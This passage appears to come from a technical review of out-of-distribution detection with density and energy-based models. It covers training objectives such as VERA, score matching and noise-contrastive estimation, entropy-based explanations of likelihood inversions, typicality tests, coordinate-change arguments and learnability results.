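A second network can replace the chains. Kim and Bengio trained a generator alongside the energy, and Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, developed a faster version, VERA. Let s be the distribution of the generator's outputs and H(s) = −E_s[log s(x)] its entropy, which measures how spread out they are. Since −E(x) = log q(x) + log Z,

E_s[−E(x)] + H(s) = log Z − KL(s||q).

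The divergence is never negative, so the left side is at most log Z and equals log Z when s = q. So log Z is the maximum, over all samplers, of the expected negative energy plus the entropy. Training the generator to maximise this sum minimises its reverse KL to the model. Reverse KL is usable here, as with the physicists' samplers, because the target's energy is known.

Training alternates between the two networks. The generator learns to produce low-energy inputs, while the entropy term keeps its outputs varied. The energy network then lowers the energy of the data and raises that of the generated samples. The entropy is hard to compute, so Kim and Bengio approximated it from scale parameters inside the generator. VERA estimates the entropy's gradient from 20 weighted samples of the generator's hidden code.

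The generator never quite catches up with the changing model. For a given generator, the energy network therefore minimises, apart from a constant,

KL(p||q) − KL(s||q).

The first term is the forward KL that maximum likelihood requires. The second is the generator's error, and subtracting it can hide mistakes in the model. Suppose the model matches the data except for a share ε of its mass, which it puts in a region without data, and the generator covers everything except that region. Both divergences equal −log(1 − ε), so they cancel and the loss does not penalise the misplaced mass. No generated samples land in the region, so training does not raise the energy there, and the monitor misses OOD inputs in that region. Training barely pushes the generator to cover the region, because omitting it adds only −log(1 − ε) to the generator's error, which is tiny when ε is small.

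If the generator produces no samples in a region that contains data, the training examples there keep lowering the energy and no generated samples raise it. The generator then produces too many samples elsewhere, which raises the energy of the familiar inputs they resemble and can cause false alarms.

Generators do not always drop modes. Grathwohl and colleagues tested the VERA generator on a dataset of stacked handwritten digits with 1,000 possible combinations. It produced 999 of them, and 998 even without the entropy term. But this test counts combinations that occur in the data, so it would not detect a low-energy region that contains no data.

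### Score matching

Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2005, needs neither Z nor samples from the model. It fits the score, which is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input. For an energy-based model the score is −∇ₓE(x), because log Z is the same everywhere and has no gradient. The loss is half the average squared difference between the model's score and the data's score. The data's score is unknown, but integration by parts turns the loss into

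E_p[½‖∇ₓE(x)‖² − ∇ₓ²E(x)] + constant,

where ∇ₓ² is the sum of the second derivatives. Minimising this puts training examples near the bottoms of energy valleys, where the slope is small and the curvature is high. Second derivatives are expensive for images, so sliced score matching estimates them along random directions. Denoising score matching avoids them by adding noise to the data and fitting the score of the noisy version.

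Score matching fits only the gradient of the energy, so it does not determine the relative energies of groups of data separated by empty regions. If a share π of the data lies in one separate group with density p₁, the log-density there is log π + log p₁(x), and taking the gradient removes log π. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) calls score matching "completely blind" to the relative mass of such groups. Each group can have its own arbitrary offset, like the day and night energies above, so a single threshold might flag a whole group of ordinary inputs. The paper suggests clustering the data, fitting a model to each cluster and weighting the models by the number of examples. Energies far from the data are even less constrained, because the loss averages only over the data and low energy elsewhere need not raise it.

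Adding noise can restore the missing information, because the groups spread as the noise grows until they overlap, and the score between them then depends on their weights. Diffusion models train at many noise levels, so they can generate each group in the right proportion, as Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. For Gaussian mixtures, they prove under mild conditions that errors in the weights are of the same order as the training loss, although a poor choice of noise levels can make the loss less sensitive to the weights.

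Their result concerns generated samples, which pass through every noise level, so it may not help a monitor that reads the energy at a single low noise level. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, still consider wrong relative weights the main limitation of energies trained through score matching. According to *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026), earlier theoretical work on score matching does not cover estimating the groups' centres and weights when both are unknown.

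Grathwohl and colleagues compared several training methods on a normalizing flow for handwritten digits. A flow has an exact likelihood, so they could train it as if Z were unknown and then measure how good the density was. They took the score-matching figures from earlier work.

| Training method | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Exact maximum likelihood | −791 |
| VERA | −1138 |
| VERA without the entropy term | −1214 |
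| Sliced score matching | −2039 |
| Persistent contrastive divergence | −4207 |
| Denoising score matching | −4363 |

Every substitute for exact maximum likelihood training gave a much lower likelihood on familiar digits. With persistent contrastive divergence, the chains produced images that looked like digits, but exact samples from the trained flow did not. A model's likelihood on familiar digits does not determine how it ranks OOD images.

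### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, turns density fitting into classification. The developer draws artificial inputs from a known distribution n(x) and trains a classifier to distinguish them from real data. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's probability that x is real is

q(x) / (q(x) + n(x)), with log q(x) = −E(x) − b,

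where b is a trainable number. The best possible classifier has q(x) = p(x), so b converges to log Z. Because n(x) is a known density, it fixes the offset that maximum likelihood leaves free. If training succeeds, thresholds on −E(x) − b can carry over from one run to the next.

The noise distribution n(x) is hard to choose. If the noise is very different from the data, a crude energy function is enough to separate them, and the classifier learns little about which real inputs are common. But if the noise is close to the data, few noise samples fall far from it, so the energies there are poorly constrained. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) left the method out of its comparison because the method assumes noise close to the true distribution.

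OuYang and colleagues avoid a separate noise distribution by adding different amounts of noise to the data and training a classifier to identify the amount. The classifier's probabilities, unlike the score, depend on the relative weights of separate groups of data. But multiplying the density at every noise level by the same function c(x) leaves those probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore add a score-matching loss and prove that the combined loss has a unique minimum at the true densities.

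### Reverse KL through a variational form

*Training Deep Energy-Based Models with f-Divergence Minimization* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2020) offers an answer to Laine and Tomlin's view that one can optimise only forward KL directly from data. An f-divergence has the form E_q[f(p(x)/q(x))], where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives forward KL, and choosing f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL.

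The obstacle is the unknown ratio p(x)/q(x). Yu and colleagues train a second network, H(x), and estimate the ratio as r(x) = exp(H(x) + E(x)). For reverse KL, their general formula becomes

KL(q||p) = max over H of {1 − E_p[1/r(x)] − E_q[log r(x)]}.

Both averages require only samples, one set from the data and one from the model. The maximum occurs when r(x) = p(x)/q(x). Training alternates between a step that improves H and a step that changes the energy to reduce the estimated divergence. Yu and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture in this way, and for each divergence the result closely matched the optimum computed from the known density.

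Reverse KL can be trained from data, but only by using an estimated ratio. That estimate was inaccurate where training examples were scarce, which is where accuracy matters most for monitoring. The model's samples still come from Langevin chains, which can leave regions unvisited. Li and Malik's objection about finite data also still applies, since Yu and colleagues warn that optimising H fully at each stage would overfit. In effect, H supplies the smoothed version of the data distribution that reverse KL requires.

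At the optimum, H(x) = log p(x) + log Z, so the monitor could use H as its score, as it could any other smoothed density. Yu and colleagues found that reverse KL gave higher-quality generated images than forward KL, but that does not show how the energies rank OOD inputs.

### The classifier energy score

The energy score of Liu and colleagues comes from an ordinary classifier. For each input, the classifier outputs one number per class, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and the softmax function turns them into class probabilities. With its temperature setting at 1, the score is

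E(x) = −log(exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_K(x)).

Liu and colleagues argue that this energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, because log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z and Z is the same for every x. The equation holds for the density that the energy defines, but ordinary classifier training does not fit that density to the inputs.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the probability of the correct class,

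exp f_y(x) / (exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_K(x)).

Adding any function c(x) to all the logits multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp c(x), so the class probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the energy changes by −c(x). For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same class probabilities as logits of 14, 11 and 10, but the energies are −4.1 and −14.1. Since c(x) can differ for every input, two classifiers with identical predictions could rank inputs by energy in opposite orders. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* similarly notes that cross-entropy does not change when the exponentiated logits are all rescaled by the same factor, so it does not determine their sum.

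The same context problem arises here, with the input x as the context. A classifier models the label y given x, and the sum inside the energy score is the partition function of that conditional distribution. This partition function varies with x, and training on labels alone doesn't constrain its value.

The score can still be useful, because c(x) is not arbitrary in real networks. Liu and colleagues note that the largest logit tends to be higher for familiar inputs. In one example, a familiar image and an OOD image had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, a monitor that accepted 95% of familiar images missed an average of 33% of OOD images with the energy score and 51% with softmax confidence. These results are not evidence that the classifiers' energies are log-densities.

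Additional training can constrain c(x). A joint energy model uses the same logits but adds a maximum-likelihood term for p(x), which brings back the sampling problems described above. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tune the classifier with a set of OOD images, using a loss that penalises familiar images whose energies are above one limit and OOD images whose energies are below another. The result depends on which OOD images the developer chooses, so it is closer to a classifier of familiar and unfamiliar inputs than to a density model.

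*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) analyses another weakness of the energy score, which comes from the classifier's last layer. This layer usually computes the logits as a linear function of a feature vector h(x). If there are 128 features and 10 classes, at least 118 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits, and these span the layer's null space. An OOD input whose features differ from those of a familiar input only along these directions has the same energy, however large the difference. Some other directions have only a small effect. Moving a distance d in the least sensitive direction perpendicular to the null space changes the logits by only d times the layer's smallest singular value.

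Any smooth density in several dimensions has contours along which it is constant, so equal energies are not a fault in themselves. But classifier training gives no reason to think inputs along the null space are equally common. Softmax confidence has the same limitation because it uses the same logits.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues add a linear layer that compresses the features before the last layer, and a penalty that discourages small singular values. The compression removes null directions from the last layer, but the logits are still a linear function of the original 128 features, so at least 118 directions in that feature space still have no effect on the logits. Any benefit must come from how the extra layer changes what the network learns.

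The results were mixed. One test used a detector trained with synthetic outliers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Reducing the features to 96 and adding the penalty lowered the miss rate, the share of OOD images accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar images are accepted, from 33.7% to 28.2%. Reducing the features to 10, which leaves the last layer with no null space if its weights have full rank, raised the miss rate to 37.6%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, reducing the features to 100 and adding the penalty lowered another detector's miss rate from 39.3% to 36.5%, but the penalty alone raised it to 65.3%.

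## Theory: why a near-perfect density can still miss unfamiliar inputs

A flexible model can avoid the errors of a single Gaussian fitted to two peaks. But even an exact model of the in-distribution density can produce a likelihood inversion, where OOD inputs get higher likelihoods than familiar ones, as in Zhang and Wischik's example of a narrow Gaussian inside a wider one.

### Entropy and average likelihood

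The entropy of a density p is H(p) = −E_p[log p(x)]. It is high when the density spreads over a large volume and low when it is concentrated. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use entropy to explain likelihood inversions. Let p be the density of in-distribution inputs, r the density of OOD inputs and q the model. The model's average log-likelihood on OOD inputs is

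E_r[log q(x)] = E_r[log r(x)] − E_r[log r(x) − log q(x)] = −H(r) − KL(r||q).

The same steps give −H(p) − KL(p||q) for in-distribution inputs. The gap between the two averages is therefore

E_p[log q(x)] − E_r[log q(x)] = KL(r||q) − KL(p||q) + H(r) − H(p).

A density monitor needs this gap to be positive, so that familiar inputs score higher on average. Maximum likelihood reduces the forward KL, KL(p||q). The term KL(r||q) measures how poorly the model describes the OOD inputs, and a developer without OOD examples cannot measure or control it. This term is different from the reverse KL used in fitting, which is KL(q||p).

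Suppose that p is the standard Gaussian N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour image. The model is perfect, so q = p, and the OOD inputs follow N(0, I/4), with half the standard deviation in every dimension. For a zero-mean Gaussian r with variance v in each of d dimensions,

KL(r||p) = (d/2)(v − 1 − log v) and H(r) − H(p) = (d/2) log v.

With v = 1/4, the KL term is 977 and the entropy term is −2,129, so the gap is 977 − 0 − 2,129 = −1,152 nats (units of natural logarithm). The OOD inputs score higher, even though the forward and reverse KL between the model and the familiar data are both zero. A direct calculation gives the same gap. The log-density of a standard Gaussian falls by half the squared distance from the origin. That squared distance averages 3,072 for familiar inputs and 768 for OOD inputs, and half the difference is 1,152.

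Even if OOD inputs have higher log-likelihoods than familiar ones on average, many individual inputs could still be in the right order. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to limit how often this can happen. If the average difference is μ and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to σ², a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, the variances are 1,536 and 96, so this probability is at least 0.998 and the monitor's AUROC is below 0.002.

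For a near-perfect model KL(p||q) is close to zero, so an average inversion requires

H(p) − H(r) > KL(r||q).

The right side is never negative, so the OOD inputs must have lower entropy than the familiar ones. This is consistent with how image models behave. Models trained on CIFAR-10 often give higher likelihoods to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but models trained on SVHN do not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. House numbers are visually simpler, which suggests lower entropy, although Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure it. Low entropy alone does not cause an inversion. Moving the centre of the OOD Gaussian a distance D from the origin leaves its entropy unchanged but adds D²/2 to KL(r||q), so the inversion disappears once D exceeds 48.

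Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images. They scored the images with Glow, a normalizing flow trained on either CIFAR-10 or photographs of faces. The AUROC was low without noise but rose close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. Noise raises the entropy of the OOD images, which could explain the improvement, but it can also make them less like anything the flow has learned. That would raise KL(r||q), so the experiment does not isolate the entropy term.

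The entropy of the OOD inputs cancels if the monitor subtracts the log-likelihood under a reference model s:

E_r[log q(x) − log s(x)] = KL(r||s) − KL(r||q).

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this helps to explain why likelihood ratios often work better than likelihoods, but the result still depends on the reference s. If s is the OOD distribution itself, the gap in the Gaussian example becomes 3,456 nats in the right direction. If s is a broad Gaussian, N(0, 4I), the gap is −864 nats and the inversion remains. The broad Gaussian fails their condition that s should describe the OOD inputs roughly as well as the familiar ones, because its KL from the OOD inputs is 2,819, compared with 977 from the familiar inputs.

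### What a near-zero KL divergence allows

In that example the true density was high at the OOD inputs. A model can also rank OOD inputs above the data when the true density there is extremely low, even if both KL divergences are almost zero. Suppose the model is

q(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) + εr(x),

where p = N(0, I) as before and ε = exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The OOD density r is N(m, I/4), and the squared length of m is 4 × 3,072 = 12,288, which puts the OOD inputs about twice as far from the origin as ordinary ones.

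Since q(x) is at least (1 − ε)p(x) everywhere, the forward KL is at most −log(1 − ε), or about 2 × 10⁻²². For the reverse KL, the convexity of KL divergence gives

KL(q||p) ≤ ε · KL(r||p) = ε · (977 + 6,144) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸,

where 6,144 is half the squared length of m. The exact value is also about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Reverse KL penalises the misplaced mass about 7,000 times as heavily as forward KL, but the penalty is still negligible.

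At a typical OOD input, almost all of q's density comes from its second term, so log q(x) is close to log r(x) − 50. Halving the standard deviation in every dimension makes r's typical log-density 2,129 nats higher than p's, so the model's log-density is 2,129 − 50 = 2,079 nats higher at typical OOD inputs than at ordinary ones. Under the true density p, it is about 4,992 nats lower. This is half the difference between the average squared distances from the origin, which are 12,288 + 768 = 13,056 for OOD inputs and 3,072 for ordinary ones.

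The entropy decomposition gives the same figures. KL(r||q) is 50, so the gap under the model is 50 − 2,129 = −2,079. Under the true density, the gap is 7,121 − 2,129 = 4,992. This kind of contamination inverts the average ranking whenever log(1/ε) is smaller than H(p) − H(r), which in this example means any ε above exp(−2,129).

Ordinary checks would not reveal the problem. A developer who generated a billion samples a second from the model would wait about 160,000 years, on average, before one came from r. The drop in likelihood on held-out data is smaller than the rounding error of standard 64-bit arithmetic. A sample-based estimate of either KL would be the same as for a perfect model.

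The result for reverse KL depends on p being positive everywhere. If p were zero where r has its mass, the reverse KL would be infinite, as in the earlier case of misplaced mass. But a developer would have to replace p with a smoothed density, which is usually positive everywhere too. Estimating reverse KL also requires samples from q, and these would almost never fall in the contaminated region.

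A tiny forward KL limits the volume of the contaminated region that a model can wrongly rate as highly as the data, but in high dimensions it hardly limits the region's width. Suppose the model spreads a share 1 − ε of its mass evenly over a cube containing the data, and a share ε evenly over a second cube. The densities are equal when the second cube has about ε times the volume of the first. In 3,072 dimensions, the second cube's sides are then only 0.15% shorter for ε = 0.01, and 1.6% shorter for ε = exp(−50).

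*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives a discrete version. A million familiar items are equally likely, and 10,000 OOD items never occur. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the OOD items, each becomes slightly more likely than a familiar item, but the average log-likelihood of familiar items falls by only about 0.01, from −13.8155. With 100 OOD items, moving 0.01% of the probability also makes each one slightly more likely than a familiar item, and the average falls by only about 0.0001.

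A region can also have little volume because it is thin. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) consider a three-dimensional model with most of its mass in a flat disc and a very small share in a thin rod. If the disc is 1 wide, the rod is 1 long, both are 0.0001 thick, and the rod holds a thousandth of the mass, the density at the rod's centre is about ten times that at the disc's centre. They therefore measure local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which inputs can vary around a point, which is two for the disc and one for the rod. They use both likelihood and intrinsic dimension to detect OOD inputs, because a high likelihood with a low intrinsic dimension suggests that a region contains little mass.

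These calculations show what the objectives permit, but they don't show what training produces. Something would have to cause a real model to place its spare density on images of house numbers rather than anywhere else. Kamkari and colleagues cite evidence that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which unrelated images share.

### Typical sets

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that OOD inputs can have high density and still lie outside the region where a model's samples fall. In a standard Gaussian, density is highest at the origin, but there is very little volume nearby. The probability of finding a sample at distance ρ from the origin is proportional to

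ρ^(d−1) · exp(−ρ²/2),

where the first factor comes from the volume of a thin shell and the second from the density. In 3,072 dimensions the product peaks at about √3,072 = 55.4, and nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58. The origin has a log-density 1,536 nats above the average, so a low-density monitor would accept it, but in practice no sample comes near it.

The typical set formalises this idea. For a single high-dimensional input, it contains every x that satisfies

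|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. For the standard Gaussian, these are the points whose squared distance from the origin is within 2δ of d. A typicality monitor flags inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. It would detect the inputs from N(0, I/4), because their log-densities are about 1,152 nats above average, while those of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of only 39.

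Nalisnick and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model trained on images of clothing. Of all the inputs tested, an all-black image had the highest density, but the model never generated one.

A typicality monitor still reduces each input to its log-density, so it misses OOD inputs with ordinary log-densities. For example, a point with one coordinate at 55.4 and all the others at zero has a typical log-density under the standard Gaussian. The monitor can also miss whole distributions. If the OOD Gaussian N(m, I/4) has its centre 48 units from the origin, its inputs have the same average log-density under p as the familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of 26 nats compared with 39 for the familiar inputs. The monitor would rate these OOD inputs as slightly more normal than the familiar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.37. The underlying limitation, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note, is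 that typicality accounts for the entropy of the familiar inputs but not of the incoming ones.

Zhang and colleagues also consider the choice of the typical set to be arbitrary. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 flips, the typical sequences have about 75 heads. The all-heads sequence is not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher total probability, so the typical set's small size and high total probability do not explain why a monitor should flag the all-heads sequence.

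The likelihood ratio can justify treating an all-heads sequence as suspicious. A faulty machine that always reports heads would produce that sequence every time, and never a mixed one, so all heads is good evidence of that fault. Similarly, a typicality monitor makes sense if OOD inputs tend to have unusually high densities. Like the case for a low-density threshold, this relies on an assumption about the OOD inputs.

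### Changing the coordinates

The waiting-time example showed that taking logarithms can reverse the order of two densities. Le Lan and Dinh turn this into a general objection. They propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a monitor's decision should not depend on which invertible encoding is used for the input. Saving a photograph in a different lossless format should not make it an anomaly. Density scores violate this principle because an encoding that stretches a region lowers the density there.

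The AUROC for inputs from N(0, I/4) under a perfect standard Gaussian model depends on the choice of coordinates. If we replace each coordinate by its cumulative probability under the standard Gaussian, familiar inputs become uniform on the unit cube. Every point in the cube has density 1, so the AUROC rises from below 0.002 to exactly 0.5. KL divergence does not depend on the coordinates, so the change comes entirely from the entropies. H(p) is now 0 and H(r) is −977, so the gap is 977 − 0 − 977 − 0 = 0. A typicality monitor also fails, since every point has exactly the average log-density.

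Changing coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a positive density p on a convex region and any continuous score s(x) above some positive minimum, there is an invertible encoding in which the density at each input equals s(x). The encoding changes only the last coordinate, stretching it at each point by a factor of p(x)/s(x). If s were 0.1 on a group of normal inputs and 1 everywhere else, a density monitor would flag the normal inputs first.

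Even when the encoded data must follow a fixed distribution, the choice of encoding can change which inputs have high density. For any two inputs in two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct an encoding that swaps their densities but leaves the distribution unchanged. They first make the data uniform, then rotate a small region around the midpoint of the two inputs. The rotation is a half-turn at the inputs and decreases to zero at the region's edge, so it swaps the inputs without changing any volumes. Undoing the first step then restores the original distribution. Normalizing flows encode data as a standard Gaussian, but this does not determine which inputs receive codes of high density.

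The argument shows that a perfect density provides no guarantee unless the coordinates suit the OOD inputs, so anyone using raw pixels is assuming that they do. It does not prove that density in pixel coordinates must fail, because these encodings are constructed using the true density, and cameras are not designed to mislead a density monitor. However, Le Lan and Dinh point out that practical choices, such as a sensor's colour response or the method of shrinking an image, already affect the coordinates.

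The change-of-variables argument does not apply directly to discrete inputs, which have probabilities instead of densities. Le Lan and Dinh note that deciding which inputs count as the same item is a similar choice, for example in how a language model divides text into tokens. The entropy decomposition holds unchanged for discrete inputs.

### The estimation-error dispute

Zhang and colleagues argue that the inversions seen in image models come from errors in the models. They think it reasonable to assume that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a picture of a house number. The two datasets would then have disjoint supports, where a distribution's support is the region in which it can produce inputs. The true density of CIFAR-10 would be zero at every house number, so a perfect model would detect them all. Changing the coordinates would not alter this, because a density of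 zero remains zero.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of this argument, agreeing that poor fit may contribute. If the supports are disjoint and the model is perfect, KL(r||q) is infinite and the average log-likelihood of OOD inputs is minus infinity, but real models give finite values. Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical about disjoint supports, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset would make its density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues call their own assumption untestable.

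Zhang and colleagues' explanation works as long as the true density is much lower at house numbers than at CIFAR-10 images, so the dispute does not need to depend on whether the density is exactly zero. In the contaminated model, the true density is positive everywhere, but its log is 4,992 nats lower at the OOD inputs than at ordinary ones, so a perfect model would detect them almost without error.

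Two of their arguments against overlapping supports are weaker. One starts from their proof that no monitor can be perfect when the supports overlap, a limit they find implausible for such different datasets. But a monitor can be nearly perfect even when the supports overlap. N(0, I) and N(0, I/4) overlap everywhere in 3,072 dimensions, yet with equal numbers of inputs from each, the likelihood ratio would misclassify fewer than one in exp(342).

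They also show that, when the distributions overlap, a poor model of the data can detect OOD inputs better than the true density. They treated a Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a second flow on 40,000 samples from it. With celebrity photographs as OOD inputs, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the less accurate second flow had 0.98. This is possible because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio rather than the true density, and a badly fitted density can happen to be closer to that ratio.

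Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the supports are disjoint, but they do not think poor fit explains the inversions. They found that OOD images scored higher than samples generated by the model itself, for which the model's density is exact. The contaminated model behaves the same way. Almost all of its samples come from p and score about 2,079 nats below the OOD inputs, yet it overestimates the true density at the OOD inputs by an enormous factor. Kamkari and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with an estimation error that has little effect on the samples.

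Typicality tests can succeed whether or not the model is accurate, so their success does not settle the question. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, take the success of a related test as a sign that a model can fail likelihood tests without being badly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may simply compensate for the model's errors by flagging inputs with unusually high likelihoods. A typicality monitor would detect the inputs from N(0, I/4) under the perfect model and the OOD inputs under the contaminated one.

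More training data would not help much. A billion examples from the contaminated distribution would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of including any OOD input, so they could not show whether the true distribution was p or q. We can say that a model is wrong about house numbers only because we know what the dataset is meant to contain.

That knowledge makes estimation error the more plausible explanation for house numbers. Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive image model, with a penalty on the density of particular OOD images, and its likelihood on familiar images stayed high. Such models can therefore represent a better ranking, but ordinary training does not find it. Entropy helps explain why such a small error is enough to cause an inversion, and why simple images tend to be the ones ranked too high. Better estimation would not help with OOD inputs that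 really do lie in high-density regions, such as the readings of a jammed sensor.

### What a detector can learn from familiar inputs alone

Zhang and colleagues prove that, even with the exact density of familiar inputs, no score works against every OOD distribution. If a score can give different inputs the same value, some other distribution produces the same scores with the same frequencies. For example, if we draw samples from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ, the new samples occupy only two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin are unchanged. The Gaussian density depends only on this distance, so density and typicality monitors can do no better than guess which of the two distributions a sample came from.

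Restricting the possible OOD distributions might avoid such cases. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study which restrictions are enough. In their setup, a learner sees only familiar examples and chooses a detector from a given family. OOD detection is learnable if the learner's expected error approaches that of the best detector in the family as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of familiar and OOD distributions.

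If all pairs are permitted, OOD detection is not learnable for any family that allows a real choice between accepting and flagging. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC if the family contains two rankings that order some pair of inputs differently.

Requiring disjoint supports does not generally make detection learnable. Detection is still not learnable if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input and has no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way, and a finite value is normally enough for learning from examples of both classes. The corresponding result for AUROC requires a finite VC dimension, a sufficiently large input space and a family that can rank any given input as the most unusual.

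Fang and colleagues also give conditions that make detection learnable:

- With disjoint supports and a finite number of possible inputs, a one-class detector can learn if its family contains almost every possible rule. For AUROC, the family must contain a perfect ranking for every permitted pair.
- With a bounded input space and a finite number of possible in-distribution sources, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each source, a single detector must come close to the lowest achievable error on familiar inputs and on every OOD distribution paired with that source.

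The guarantee for finite input spaces has little practical value for digital images, even though they meet its requirement. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. A learner that accepts only the images in its training set could eventually see every familiar image, but it could need roughly as many examples as there are possible familiar images. The compatibility condition is more realistic, though checking it requires knowing which OOD distributions might occur.

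*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learning. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to be enough for all permitted pairs of distributions. Non-uniform learnability only requires the learner to succeed eventually on each pair, so some pairs can need far more examples than others. The table gives the paper's results for learners that may use any detection rule.

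| Assumptions | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the densities is Hölder continuous | Yes | If the familiar support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and the familiar support is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
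| As above, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a maximum diameter |

If we assume only that familiar and OOD inputs have disjoint supports, the two can still be arbitrarily close together, so no finite set of familiar examples is enough to locate the boundary between them. If a fraction α of all inputs is OOD, no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). For α = 0.1 this limit is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 error of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

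Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture, from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work, that a finite VC dimension is enough when the family contains a perfect detector. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This family has a VC dimension of 1, but a learner cannot tell from a finite sample of familiar numbers which number to exclude.

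If OOD inputs are always more than a distance τ from the familiar support, the learner can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept everything inside the balls. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms decrease as the balls cover more of the familiar inputs. If the familiar support is convex, the learner can instead accept everything in the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. This can fail when the familiar inputs lie mostly on the boundary. For example, if nearly all of them are on a circle, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. Requiring familiar inputs to have a density rules this out, because no mass can then lie on the boundary.

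Hölder continuity is the assumption most relevant to density monitors. It limits how quickly a density f can change, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ. If the familiar density is high at some point, it must also be positive nearby, and if the familiar and OOD supports are disjoint, no OOD input can occur there. A learner can therefore estimate the density and accept inputs only in regions where it is high enough. This argument requires that OOD inputs never fall within the familiar support, whereas Bishop's argument for a density threshold requires them to be uniformly distributed.

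These methods can need an enormous amount of data. In d dimensions, covering a ball of radius 2τ takes at least 2^d balls of radius τ, which is about 10^925 for a small colour image. The number is far smaller if familiar images vary in only a few directions, but the learner then depends on that structure as well as on the gap between familiar and OOD inputs.

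## Experiments that vary the training objective

To test most cleanly whether the KL direction affects a monitor, researchers would fit one density model to the same training set twice, once by forward KL and once by reverse KL. They would then calibrate both versions in the same way and compare their misses on the same OOD inputs. No published study appears to have done this for a density over inputs. The closest experiments either change the KL direction without measuring detection or measure detection after changing something else.

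### Studies that change the divergence

Yu and colleagues used their variational method to fit energy-based models with forward and reverse KL, keeping the network and training settings the same. They compared the generated images using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. Changing from forward to reverse KL lowered the FID from 37.4 to 33.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 37.4 to 26.8 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger, two divergences that treat the data and the model symmetrically, gave even lower FIDs on both datasets, so a more mode-seeking objective doesn't always give a lower FID.

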